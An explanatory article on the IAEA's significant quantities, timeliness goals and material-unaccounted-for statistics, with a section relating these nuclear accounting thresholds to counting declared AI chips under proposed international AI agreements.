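# Significant quantities and detection goals: numerical thresholds for missing nuclear material and missing AI chips

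## What significant quantities, timeliness goals and material unaccounted for are

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental organisation that checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. These checks, called safeguards, rest largely on bookkeeping. A state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The agency uses three numbers to judge a shortfall. The significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The timeliness goal is the time within which the agency aims to detect that such an amount is missing. Material unaccounted for is the difference between the recorded and measured stock. Measurement error can produce a difference even when nobody has taken anything. Researchers drafting possible international agreements on artificial intelligence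 face a similar problem with the specialised chips that train AI systems, because inspectors may not find all the chips an owner has declared.

CNN (2023) reported that in March 2023, IAEA inspectors in Libya found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium were not at the location the state had declared. To decide whether such a gap matters, an inspector has to consider what the material is, how much is missing, and how accurately it could have been measured.

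### From declaration to inspection

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the procedure. The state sends the agency an initial report of all the material it holds, and the agency uses the report to build its own inventory for the state. The agency then defines material balance areas, which are zones in or around a plant where the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, everything inside. The operator records each receipt and shipment, and the state reports the changes to the agency. Typically once a year, the operator takes stock by counting or measuring the material present. Inspectors arrive during the stocktaking or soon after, compare the operator's list with the records, and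 count, weigh and sample the material themselves.

The stocktaking closes the account for the period and yields the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount that should be present according to the books, and the closing stock is the amount the operator measured. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. The book stock is then 120 kg. If the operator measures 119.2 kg, MUF is 0.8 kg. If the operator measures 120.5 kg, MUF is minus 0.5 kg. This apparent gain is possible because measurement errors can run in either direction.

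Whether an MUF of 0.8 kg is worrying depends on the type of facility. Item facilities, which include most reactors and fuel stores, keep material in countable units that stay intact while they are there. Their MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to an accounting mistake or missing material. Bulk facilities handle liquid, powder or gas. They include enrichment plants, fuel fabrication plants and the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. Because the operator can't count material in these forms, it has to measure volumes, take samples and calculate the amount, and every step adds some error. A little material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where the operator mostly estimates it from models of the equipment. The agency therefore expects a nonzero MUF at a bulk facility and compares it with sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone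 would produce. If sigma MUF is 0.5 kg, an MUF of 0.8 kg is unremarkable.

### The significant quantity

The significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which, in the agency's judgement, one cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for what is lost in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The 2022 glossary has these values:

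| Material | Category | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 t |
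| Depleted uranium | Indirect use | 20 t |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 t |

Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor to change one element into another. Plutonium in used reactor fuel counts as direct-use material, although someone would first have to separate it from intensely radioactive waste. Indirect-use material needs enrichment or irradiation first, so its significant quantities are much larger.

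The enriched-uranium rows give only the weight of the isotope uranium-235. The total weight of one SQ is about 28 kg for uranium enriched to 90% and 1,875 kg for reactor fuel enriched to 4%. Ten tonnes of natural uranium, at about 0.7%, contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, close to the figure for low enriched uranium. The Libyan drums held about a quarter of an SQ.

### Conversion time and the timeliness goal

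To decide how often to inspect, the agency estimates a conversion time, the time someone would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the conversion plants exist, staff have rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are finished and tested. It excludes the time for transport and final assembly. The estimated conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium oxide, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium.

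The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting an abrupt diversion of one SQ. Diversion means removing declared material from peaceful use, for weapons or for unknown purposes. It is abrupt when a state removes one SQ in a single action. If the state removes that amount gradually over the year, the IAEA calls the diversion protracted and looks for signs of it at the stocktaking that closes the account. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set the goals at one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material and one year for indirect-use material. Inspection activities at a pond of used fuel would therefore have to be frequent enough to reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within three months. The goals can be longer in a state where the agency has concluded that no undeclared material or activities exist.

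### Detection probability and false alarm probability

Inspectors rarely measure everything, so they can miss a real loss. Detection probability is the chance that they find a loss of a stated size if it has occurred. The agency commonly plans for 90%, 50% or 20%, and works out from that how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the group, D is the smallest number of items that would have to be empty for the stated amount to be missing, and β is the chance of failing to detect the loss, so 1 − β is the detection probability. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. One SQ is 8 kg, so at least four containers would have to be empty. Inspectors must open 44 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 16 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise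 an empty container. Where measurement error could hide a defect, the agency divides the sample among several methods, some precise enough to detect that only part of the contents is missing.

False alarm probability is the chance that a test signals missing material when nobody has diverted any. The agency sets it before running the test and keeps it low. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example; the 2001 edition put the usual figure at 5% or less. At 1%, an agency that tested 100 accounts in a year from which nothing had been diverted should expect about one false alarm, which somebody would have to investigate. A test that tolerates larger gaps raises fewer false alarms but misses more real losses.

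### Error, danger and violation

People who argue about missing material often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, whether it is large enough to be dangerous, and whether it is a violation.

A gap can be real but smaller than an SQ. If a fuel store is short of one fresh assembly holding 500 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment, measurement error can't explain the gap, because assemblies are counted individually. Yet the assembly contains 20 kg of uranium-235, a little over a quarter of an SQ. More worryingly, measurement error can also hide the loss of a whole SQ. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its account. On 1,000 kg of plutonium that is 10 kg, which is more than an SQ.

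The glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. A state can violate its agreement even when all its declared material is in place, by keeping other material that it never declared. It can also lose material without violating the agreement. The accounting rules include an entry for accidental loss, and the state must send a special report when a loss exceeds specified limits. The glossary, including its SQ table, has no legal status of its own.

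Several steps separate a gap from a finding of violation. Inspectors first record a discrepancy, which is an inconsistency within the records or between the records and what they observed. If nobody can explain it, the agency may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing. Some discrepancies are immediately classed as possible anomalies, meaning conditions that might result from diversion and call for further inquiry. In 2001 the IAEA set the threshold for this at 1 SQ. The 2022 text refers instead to a "significant inventory difference" arising from evaluation of the material balance, which leaves the agency more room to judge.

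The Libyan case shows that these questions are separate. Drums are counted as individual items, so measurement error could hardly explain their absence. The amount was well below an SQ, and the uranium was ore concentrate, which would need much more processing before it could be used in an explosive. Counting drums could not establish whether Libya had violated its agreement. But the definition of diversion includes removal for unknown purposes, which puts some pressure on a state in this position because the agency need not prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

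### Why missing AI chips raise the same questions

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a specialised data-centre processor that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is the long computation that fits a model to data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision (the number of binary digits used for each value). An H100 running at that rate for a day would do about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, applies the unit to the largest developers. A chip's H100-equivalent value depends on the precision chosen, because a newer chip may gain more speed at one precision than at another.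 In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated, using 8-bit operations, that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

Several proposed agreements would have states declare their chips and admit inspectors. Of these, the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed limits. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt to the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and bars concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If an inspector found fewer chips than a state had declared, they would have to ask whether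 the count was wrong, whether the missing chips were enough to be dangerous, and whether the state had violated the agreement, as in Libya.

Chips seem easier to account for accurately than plutonium because they are separate items that can be counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count them and check each one's unique identifier. As at an item facility, the gap should then be zero. Nobody has accounts that accurate for all the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The 4.5 million figure reflects only a gap in public knowledge, since no state has declared those chips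 and then failed to produce them.

Judging how many missing chips would be dangerous is much harder, because no table of significant quantities exists for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, which is similar in concept to the SQ. The corresponding figure for an inspector would be a chip threshold, the number of missing H100-equivalents at which a shortfall becomes a serious concern. Time matters, as it does with plutonium, because fewer chips can in principle complete the same training run if their owner waits longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) does not define "large-scale" computing precisely, because a figure could wrongly suggest that a specific quantity is known to be significant. It also points to a practical lower limit for the threshold. A hundred high-end gaming processors,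 which anyone can buy, match the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule about tens of AI chips would soon cover consumer hardware.

A missing chip does not prove a violation, since it may have failed and been scrapped without anyone updating the register. A developer could also exceed the draft agreement's 10^24 limit using only chips in their declared racks, and even a perfect count would not detect it.

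## How the IAEA derives and uses the significant quantity

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the IAEA's safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives the technical aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, other explosive devices or unknown purposes, and "the deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". It doesn't specify an amount of material or a detection time. In an early-1980s account of its safeguards, the IAEA explained that it had to put numbers on four things before it could plan inspections or judge its own performance: what quantity is significant, how soon detection must come to be timely, how high the risk of detection should be, and how many false alarms are tolerable.

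### Where the weights came from

For direct-use material, the agency started from an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons. The IAEA cites that report for its "threshold amounts", the approximate quantities a state would need for a single explosive device: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of high enriched uranium or 8 kg of uranium-233. Those amounts referred to nearly pure isotopes. Civilian plants hold material in many different mixtures, so the agency kept the weights but applied them to a wider range of material. It acknowledged that its significant quantities matched the threshold amounts in weight "though not exactly in composition". The 8 kg covers plutonium of almost any isotopic make-up, and the 25 kg refers to the uranium-235 contained in uranium enriched to 20% or more. At exactly 20% enrichment, one significant quantity is therefore 125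 kg of uranium.

The IAEA adopted figures recommended by a panel of experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI submitted numerical estimates to the agency's director of safeguards in 1977. SAGSI described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such. The agency presented them to its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, and intended to use them until it developed better ones. The weights in the 2022 glossary are the same as those the agency called provisional in the early 1980s.

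The SQ figures assume a state making its first nuclear explosive, according to a 1992 IAEA paper by Thomas Shea that Cochran and Paine (1995) cite in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*. The agency knew that established nuclear powers could make a bomb with less material, but it excluded their techniques as special cases. Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, disagreed and asked the agency to cut its direct-use figures to about one-eighth.

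Their report reprints the September 1994 reply from Bruno Pellaud, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department. Pellaud wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, considering the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology, and the cost of safeguards, and had never found sufficient reason to change them. Cost has no bearing on how much plutonium a bomb needs, so Pellaud was in effect conceding that the SQ is partly a decision about how much inspection governments will pay for. The agency had been fairly open about this in its account from the early 1980s, which said that nobody could deduce the goals from physical or technical axioms because policy also entered into the choice.

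### What the number includes

The SQ is larger than a critical mass because it includes the material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing. It is the amount that would have to leave the declared stock. This suits inspectors, who can measure what is missing from a store but can't follow it into a secret workshop.

The SQ is the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA says it can't rule out a bomb. The agency doesn't claim that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for any particular state, or that 7 kg is harmless. People often describe the SQ as the minimum amount needed for a bomb, but Moore (2025) considers this a mistake in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

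The appropriate figure also depends on the adversary. A national system that protects material against thieves or terrorists may treat a much smaller amount as significant, for instance because plutonium is toxic. IAEA inspectors watch for governments that want nuclear weapons, and even one weapon requires a relatively large amount of material. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and, according to Moore, uses 4 kg for plutonium.

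### Why the agency fixes the line in advance

A fixed quantity helps the IAEA decide which discrepancies deserve a serious investigation. The amount of material involved is a sensible guide, since a government can't make a bomb without enough of it. Inspectors find too many discrepancies to pursue them all with equal effort. In 1982 the agency carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. It reported that each year's checks turned up numerous anomalies and inconsistencies, usually because of printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors or faulty instruments.

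A detection goal based on how dangerous the missing material would be stays the same when instruments can't meet it, so everyone can see how far they fall short. Another option was to base the goal on what the instruments could detect. That would have made it loosest at the plants with the worst measurements, even though 8 kg of plutonium from those plants is just as dangerous.

The Safeguards Criteria, the standard inspection rules that the agency developed between 1988 and 1995, use the same significant quantity for every state, regardless of its industry or apparent intentions. The rules are based on the premise that the agency can't rule out the existence of the plants needed to convert diverted material, whatever else it knows about a state. Inspectors therefore don't have to decide which governments to trust. The agency had written a few years earlier that it had neither the authority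 nor the means to evaluate a state's future nuclear intentions. A common threshold also makes inspections easier to accept, because each government can see that its neighbours face the same one.

Applying the same threshold to every country overstates the danger in a country that cannot turn plutonium into metal, and effort spent there is not available elsewhere. The case for a common threshold rests partly on deterrence. In the early 1980s the agency aimed to make secret diversion so risky that a government set on having weapons would prefer another route, such as withdrawing from the treaty, which takes three months' notice and would alarm other states at once. For this to work, the government must expect that inspectors would probably notice the loss of a bomb's worth of material, even if the agency considers it trustworthy.

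### From conversion time to timeliness goal

The IAEA starts from the conversion time when deciding how often to inspect, because the significant quantity alone isn't enough to set a schedule. If the agency raises the alarm within the conversion time, other governments can still act before a bomb exists.

On SAGSI's advice, the agency provisionally set the detection time for a diversion at the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, meaning one to three times as long. The table shows the conversion times, which are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, beside the goals the IAEA listed in 2001 for states where it had not ruled out undeclared material and activities.

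| Form of the material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals for irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium equal the longest conversion time in each range. For metal, the goal is about three times the conversion time, the most that SAGSI's rule permits. In the early 1980s the agency aimed to detect losses of plutonium and high enriched uranium within two to three weeks, but it later relaxed this goal to one month. Under the one-month goal, a state that had prepared everything could finish the metal parts about three weeks before the agency's deadline for detecting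 the loss, which is one reason critics call the goals too slow.

How serious this is depends on how well prepared the state is, because the conversion time assumes thorough preparation. In 2001 the agency also assumed that the diversion was part of a planned sequence of actions, chosen to keep the project from being discovered before at least one device was complete. Few states would be so well prepared, so the real interval between a theft and a bomb would usually be longer than the conversion time, though nobody can say by how much.

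American arms control policy has applied a similar test to treaties that limit weapons. By this test, verification is good enough if it reveals a violation before it becomes militarily significant, while the other side can still respond and deny the violator any advantage. Inspectors can miss the first hidden missile as long as they find the hidden missiles while there are still too few to matter. The size a violation can safely reach depends on how long the response would take, because a country that needs two years to rebuild its defences has to discover cheating much earlier than one that needs two months. The SQ has to be paired with the timeliness goal for the same reason.

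The two standards put the line in very different places because a first bomb may change far more for a state that has none than one extra bomb changes between countries that each have thousands of warheads. In the early 1980s, the IAEA wrote that the diversion of a single SQ by a state without nuclear weapons might have considerable political repercussions and local military significance, while the same diversion in a nuclear-weapon state would hardly have any political or military meaning. The agency also expected the significance to differ widely among states without weapons. It therefore described the SQ as a technical definition for designing and evaluating inspections, which is a more modest claim than saying that 8 kg is the threshold of danger in every state.

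Inspectors can't meet the shorter goals by taking stock more often. Before a full stocktaking at a plant that handles powder or liquid, the operator normally has to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert the material into a form it can measure accurately. The IAEA noted that this often takes more than seven to ten days, so an operator who took stock that often would never produce anything. The agency thought operators could manage at most four shutdowns a year, and most were reluctant to accept more than one or two. That is often enough for low enriched uranium, whose goal is a year, but not nearly often enough for separated plutonium.

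The agency fills the gap with other methods. Automatic cameras photograph used-fuel storage ponds at short intervals, and an inspector who reviews the film every two or three months can spot an unreported removal within the three-month goal. At plants that process plutonium, inspectors frequently verify part of the stock while the process runs, and at some larger plants they are present continuously. They can also seal containers that nobody is using, so that they need to check only the seal on the next visit.

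### The inspection goal

The SQ and the timeliness goal describe what the agency would like to detect. The agency uses them to derive an inspection goal for each facility, which inspectors there try to achieve. The goal's quantity component covers the work needed to conclude that nobody diverted 1 SQ or more between one stocktaking and the next, and that nobody secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the site. Its timeliness component covers the periodic checks needed to conclude that nobody abruptly diverted 1 SQ or more during the calendar year.

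The agency needs both because protracted and abrupt diversions are hard to detect for different reasons. When a state removes a little material at a time, the annual stocktaking is soon enough but has to be accurate. An abrupt diversion leaves a large shortfall that even a rough check would reveal, but inspectors have to check before the state has had time to use the material.

In the early 1980s the IAEA thought that both abrupt and gradual diversion were unlikely, and that abrupt diversion was the less likely of the two. A government that took several SQs at once would know that the next stocktaking would expose it, and the treaty allowed it to leave on three months' notice. It might have more reason to build up a secret reserve over several years for use in an emergency. The agency still kept the short detection times because it expected more countries to acquire plants that separate plutonium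 or enrich uranium.

The IAEA has since widened its definition of abrupt diversion slightly. In 2001 it counted only the removal of 1 SQ or more within a short time. The 2022 definition can also include a smaller amount, if the state takes it in a single action and it forms a large part of the declared stock. For example, the sudden disappearance of 4 kg of plutonium from a laboratory that holds 5 kg might now qualify, even though 1 SQ of plutonium is 8 kg.

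FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, notes that the IAEA emphasizes the quantity component more than the other in its overall evaluation, because quantity contributes more to the conclusion that a state has diverted nothing.

An inspection goal can be much stricter than 1 SQ where meeting it takes little extra effort. At a typical research reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies and aim to detect even one missing assembly, which normally holds no more than 400 grams of high enriched uranium, a small fraction of an SQ. They have the same goal at a common type of power reactor, where each assembly contains at most half an SQ of plutonium.

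At large plants that process powders and liquids, the goal may have to be looser. In a few cases, mostly at fuel plants for low enriched uranium, measurement uncertainty and other factors led the IAEA to accept a goal of up to five SQs. It admitted that checks inside the plant might then not detect the diversion of one SQ with the 90–95% confidence it wanted, and called the situation "obviously not entirely satisfactory". It argued, however, that the state would still have to enrich the uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, and that inspectors would have further chances to detect the diversion. This argument works for low enriched uranium but would be much weaker for separated plutonium, which needs neither step.

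Each inspection goal applies to one facility, so the goals don't cover a state that takes less than an SQ from each of several sites. The agency judged this strategy unattractive to states because many operators and their staff would have to cooperate. It added that an inspection regime strict enough to prevent it would be politically unacceptable. But the danger depends on the total a state has collected, so a goal set for each facility only approximates the threshold it is based on.

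### From a significant quantity to a sample size

At a store of sealed cans or other countable items, the SQ determines how many items the inspectors check. If inspectors choose n of the N cans at random, any particular can has a probability of 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. If D cans together hold one SQ, inspectors miss the loss of an SQ only if all D are left out, which has a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the loss, and solving for n gives the formula stated earlier, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

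Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. One SQ is 8 kg, so D is 4. If the agency wants a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, and 200 × (1 − 0.562) is about 87.5, so the inspectors check 88 cans, or 44% of the store. They would check the same share of a store with 100 cans or 1,000, because the share depends only on β and D. The formula slightly overestimates the number of cans they need to check. An exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never drawing the same can twice, gives 87.

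Inspectors who check 88 cans to detect the loss of 8 kg also have a fair chance of detecting smaller losses:

| Cans emptied | Plutonium missing | Chance that the 88 checks include an empty can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kg | 44% |
| 2 | 4 kg | 69% |
| 3 | 6 kg | 83% |
| 4 | 8 kg | 90% |
| 8 | 16 kg | 99% |

Pellaud made the same general point in his 1994 letter, describing the assurance that safeguards provide as a continuum rather than a step, since inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. He was clearly right about a store like this one, where a government that took 6 kg, believing this was safely below the threshold, would still face an 83% chance of discovery. His reply is less convincing for plants that measure powders and liquids, where measurement error can hide a small loss.

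Lowering the SQ to 4 kg would reduce D in the formula to 2 and raise the sample from 88 cans to 137. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would require inspections about twice as often, a heavy burden for an agency that is chronically short of money, and considers this the reason any change is politically charged. In the store of 200 cans, inspectors would open about 56% more cans on each full check but would not have to come more often, because the conversion time of plutonium doesn't depend on the SQ. Moore's estimate fits better at a plant that produces plutonium steadily, where the time needed to accumulate one SQ would halve.

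So far the calculation has treated every can as full or empty. If each affected can had lost only a tenth of its contents, 40 cans would have to be affected before 8 kg was missing. Inspectors would then need to check only 12 cans by the formula, with about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 40. But they would need an instrument that could detect 0.2 kg missing from a can that should hold 2 kg, and such measurements are slower and more expensive. The agency therefore checks many items with quick measurements and a few with very precise ones.

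The 90% figure covers only counting and measuring. Seals and cameras should raise the chance of detection, but in the early 1980s the IAEA had no method for calculating the combined probability at a plant that used them together with accounting. It also couldn't know how a government would judge the risk of being caught, on which the deterrent effect depends. Inspectors can use the formula to set a consistent amount of work for any stock of countable items, including computer chips, but not to calculate the probability that a state will be caught.

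### How the wording changed between 2001 and 2022

Both editions of the agency's glossary give the same definition of the SQ and the same table of values, apart from small differences in presentation, but the agency's treatment of time changed considerably between them.

In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion and its detection. This was to roughly match the conversion time, unless the agency had concluded that the state had no undeclared material or activities. In 2022 the IAEA redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, which is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ of metal suitable for a weapon. A state might divert used fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and convert the product to metal at a hidden site. Under the older definition, inspectors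 had a deadline that ran from the diversion. The newer one lets planners consider how long each step would take in the state concerned, and look for signs of later steps as well as for the missing material.

The corresponding entries in the 2022 edition no longer list the goals of one month, three months and one year. They still give the conversion times, but the agency now says it uses these times to determine timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria. In 2001 it described these criteria as the activities it considered necessary to fulfil its responsibilities. By 2022 it relied on them mainly where it had no plan designed for the individual state. Under the 2001 edition, a facility had fully attained its inspection goal when inspectors had met all the relevant criteria and resolved in good time every anomaly involving 1 SQ or more. The 2022 entry on the inspection goal omits this standard.

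These revisions are part of a longer history of IAEA safeguards, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in *Safeguards Culture*, divide into four main stages: initial development, adaptation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the years before 1991, integrated safeguards, and the State-level concept, under which the agency considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole. The detection goals of 1977 date from the second stage, when inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, the agency began to look for what states had not declared, and a fixed deadline for detecting that declared material was missing then covered only part of its work.

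The agency still uses the SQ as its planning unit. When it designs inspections for a particular state, it sets performance targets. The 2022 glossary gives the example of a required probability of detecting the diversion of 1 SQ within a given period. The probability and the period can now vary from state to state, but 1 SQ of plutonium is still 8 kg for every state.

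## The argument that the quantities are too large and detection too slow

In 1995, Cochran and Paine proposed cutting the significant quantities eightfold, from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to about 3 kg for high enriched uranium. Cochran, a physicist, repeated the proposal in a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a Washington research group whose director, Henry Sokolski, has pressed the case since. These critics say the agency looks only for losses that are too large and checks too rarely for anyone to act in time on what it finds.

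### How little material a bomb needs

Cochran and Paine argued that weapon designers had learned since 1945 to get a larger explosion from less material, and that enough of this knowledge had reached the unclassified literature for a state without nuclear weapons to use it. A threshold that assumes a Second World War design would then be too high for a state building its first weapon with this knowledge. According to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*, a news report from May 2021, they called the agency's values "technically indefensible" in their paper, and Cochran, by then retired, still thought so.

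Since the agency sets aside the techniques of established nuclear powers, the disagreement is about whether a government building its first device would rely on a design that needs less nuclear material. Unclassified writing can show that such a design is possible, but not that a particular government would manage to build it or trust it without a test.

The agency's own definition supports the critics' argument, because it depends on whether a bomb can be ruled out. To rule one out at 4 kg, the agency would have to be confident that no newcomer could build one with that amount, and that confidence is hard to justify. The allowance for processing losses doesn't justify the current threshold either, at least against an eightfold cut. If 1 kg is enough for a finished weapon, losses alone could justify a threshold of 8 kg only if the state lost seven-eighths of the material it took.

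Sokolski made a milder proposal in 2021, saying that the agency should cut its significant quantities by more than half and inspect at least twice as often. His argument was mainly about how large an explosion should count, rather than the bomb-maker's skill. Al Jazeera described the agency's figures as corresponding to a weapon about as powerful as the ones the United States dropped on Japan. NPEC commissioned an analyst, Eva Lisowski, to simulate a crude one-kilotonne weapon, about a twentieth as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, in five Middle Eastern cities. With most people indoors, she estimated between 32,000 and 146,000 deaths per city, not counting later cancers. These figures depend on assumptions about fallout, weather and shelter, but even if they were several times too high, a government with such a weapon could still threaten its neighbours.

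Whether to cut the SQ by half or to an eighth is a policy choice that depends on how skilled a bomb-maker the agency plans for and how small an explosion it wants to guard against.

### An alarm that leaves no time to respond

The objection about timing would stand even if 8 kg were the right amount. Cochran accepted the agency's shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days for metal, and compared it with 1945, when by his reckoning the Los Alamos laboratory finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the agency gave itself a month to detect the loss.

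A shorter goal would help less than one might expect. The time that governments have to act is

time to respond = conversion time − detection time

If a state diverts 8 kg of plutonium metal just after an inspection and can finish the weapon parts in ten days, inspectors who come once a month will discover the loss about twenty days after the parts are ready. If they come every ten days, so that the detection goal equals the conversion time, they will discover it on the day the state finishes, which leaves governments no time to respond. Visits every two days would leave eight days for the inspectors to rule out a mistake, the agency's staff to report to the Board of Governors, the Board to report to the United Nations Security Council, and the Council to agree on something that changed the state's mind. Cochran thought that the conversion time was too short even for the two reports. If a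 response takes longer than the conversion, neither frequent inspections nor continuous camera surveillance can detect the diversion early enough.

Iran's case gives some idea of how long a response can take. Larrimore, a retired official who joined the agency's safeguards department in 1985, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the director general told the Board in June 2003 that Iran had failed to report imported uranium and where it had stored and processed it. The Board declared Iran non-compliant in 2005, and the Security Council passed two resolutions in 2006. That response took roughly three years, about a hundred times as long as the ten days in the example, though governments would surely move faster if a bomb's worth of plutonium had vanished from a store.

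Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, a set of slides from October 2025, compares the official goals with NPEC's estimates:

| Material | Official goal | NPEC's conversion time | Is timely detection possible, according to NPEC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal | 1 month | 7–10 days | No |
| Fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1 month | 7–10 days | No |
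| Used fuel | 3 months | 1–3 months, or 7–10 days if a plant to process it is ready | Not in countries with plants that make nuclear fuel, declared or secret |
| Low enriched uranium | 1 year | Weeks to months | Not in countries with enrichment plants, declared or secret |

In 2005, Cochran recommended setting each detection goal at the short end of the range of conversion times. He believed that even this would give too little warning, so he also argued that states without nuclear weapons should not hold an SQ of separated plutonium or high enriched uranium, and should not have enrichment plants or any but the smallest reprocessing plants. He wanted to end even small-scale reprocessing research in these states, because it trains people in the skills a weapons programme needs.

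Acting on this argument would take much more than changing a number in a glossary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right", and Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, have built such plants under safeguards. If Cochran was right about the timing, more inspectors could not make those plants safe. Governments would have to give them up or accept that a warning might come too late.

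The agency's defenders can answer that the ten-day case assumes a state that has prepared everything in advance, and that such a state may reveal itself before it takes any declared plutonium. The agency used similar reasoning when it introduced integrated safeguards, a lighter regime for states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It lengthened the goal for used fuel at reactors in those states from three months to a year because it assumed it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. This was the only change to the timeliness goals in 40 years, according to Larrimore, and it lengthened a goal when NPEC wanted shorter ones.

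An alarm that comes too late to stop a bomb may still help by deterring governments from trying to build one. A government that expects exposure within a month has to reckon with sanctions or an attack even if it gets its bomb first. But Larrimore, like the critics, thinks inspectors should chiefly aim to give the Board early warning, so that governments have time to act.

Even the existing goals can be met only if the equipment works. Sokolski cites an internal IAEA audit from May 2005, when most of the agency's remote sensors didn't show from day to day whether they were switched on. Over six years, surveillance cameras had blacked out for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions, and the agency learned of this only when inspectors came to collect the recordings, as they had to every 90 days. He recommends surveillance in near real time. That would make detection much faster, but governments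 would still have at most ten days to respond if plutonium metal went missing.

### Centrifuges and the one-year goal

The time a state needs to turn low enriched uranium into weapon-grade material depends on the technology. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning the uranium as a gas at high speed. Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's paper, said that a plant using the older method, gaseous diffusion, typically needs months to reach full production after a change in what it makes, while a centrifuge plant needs hours. A centrifuge plant is also much smaller and uses far less electricity, which makes a secret one hard to find.

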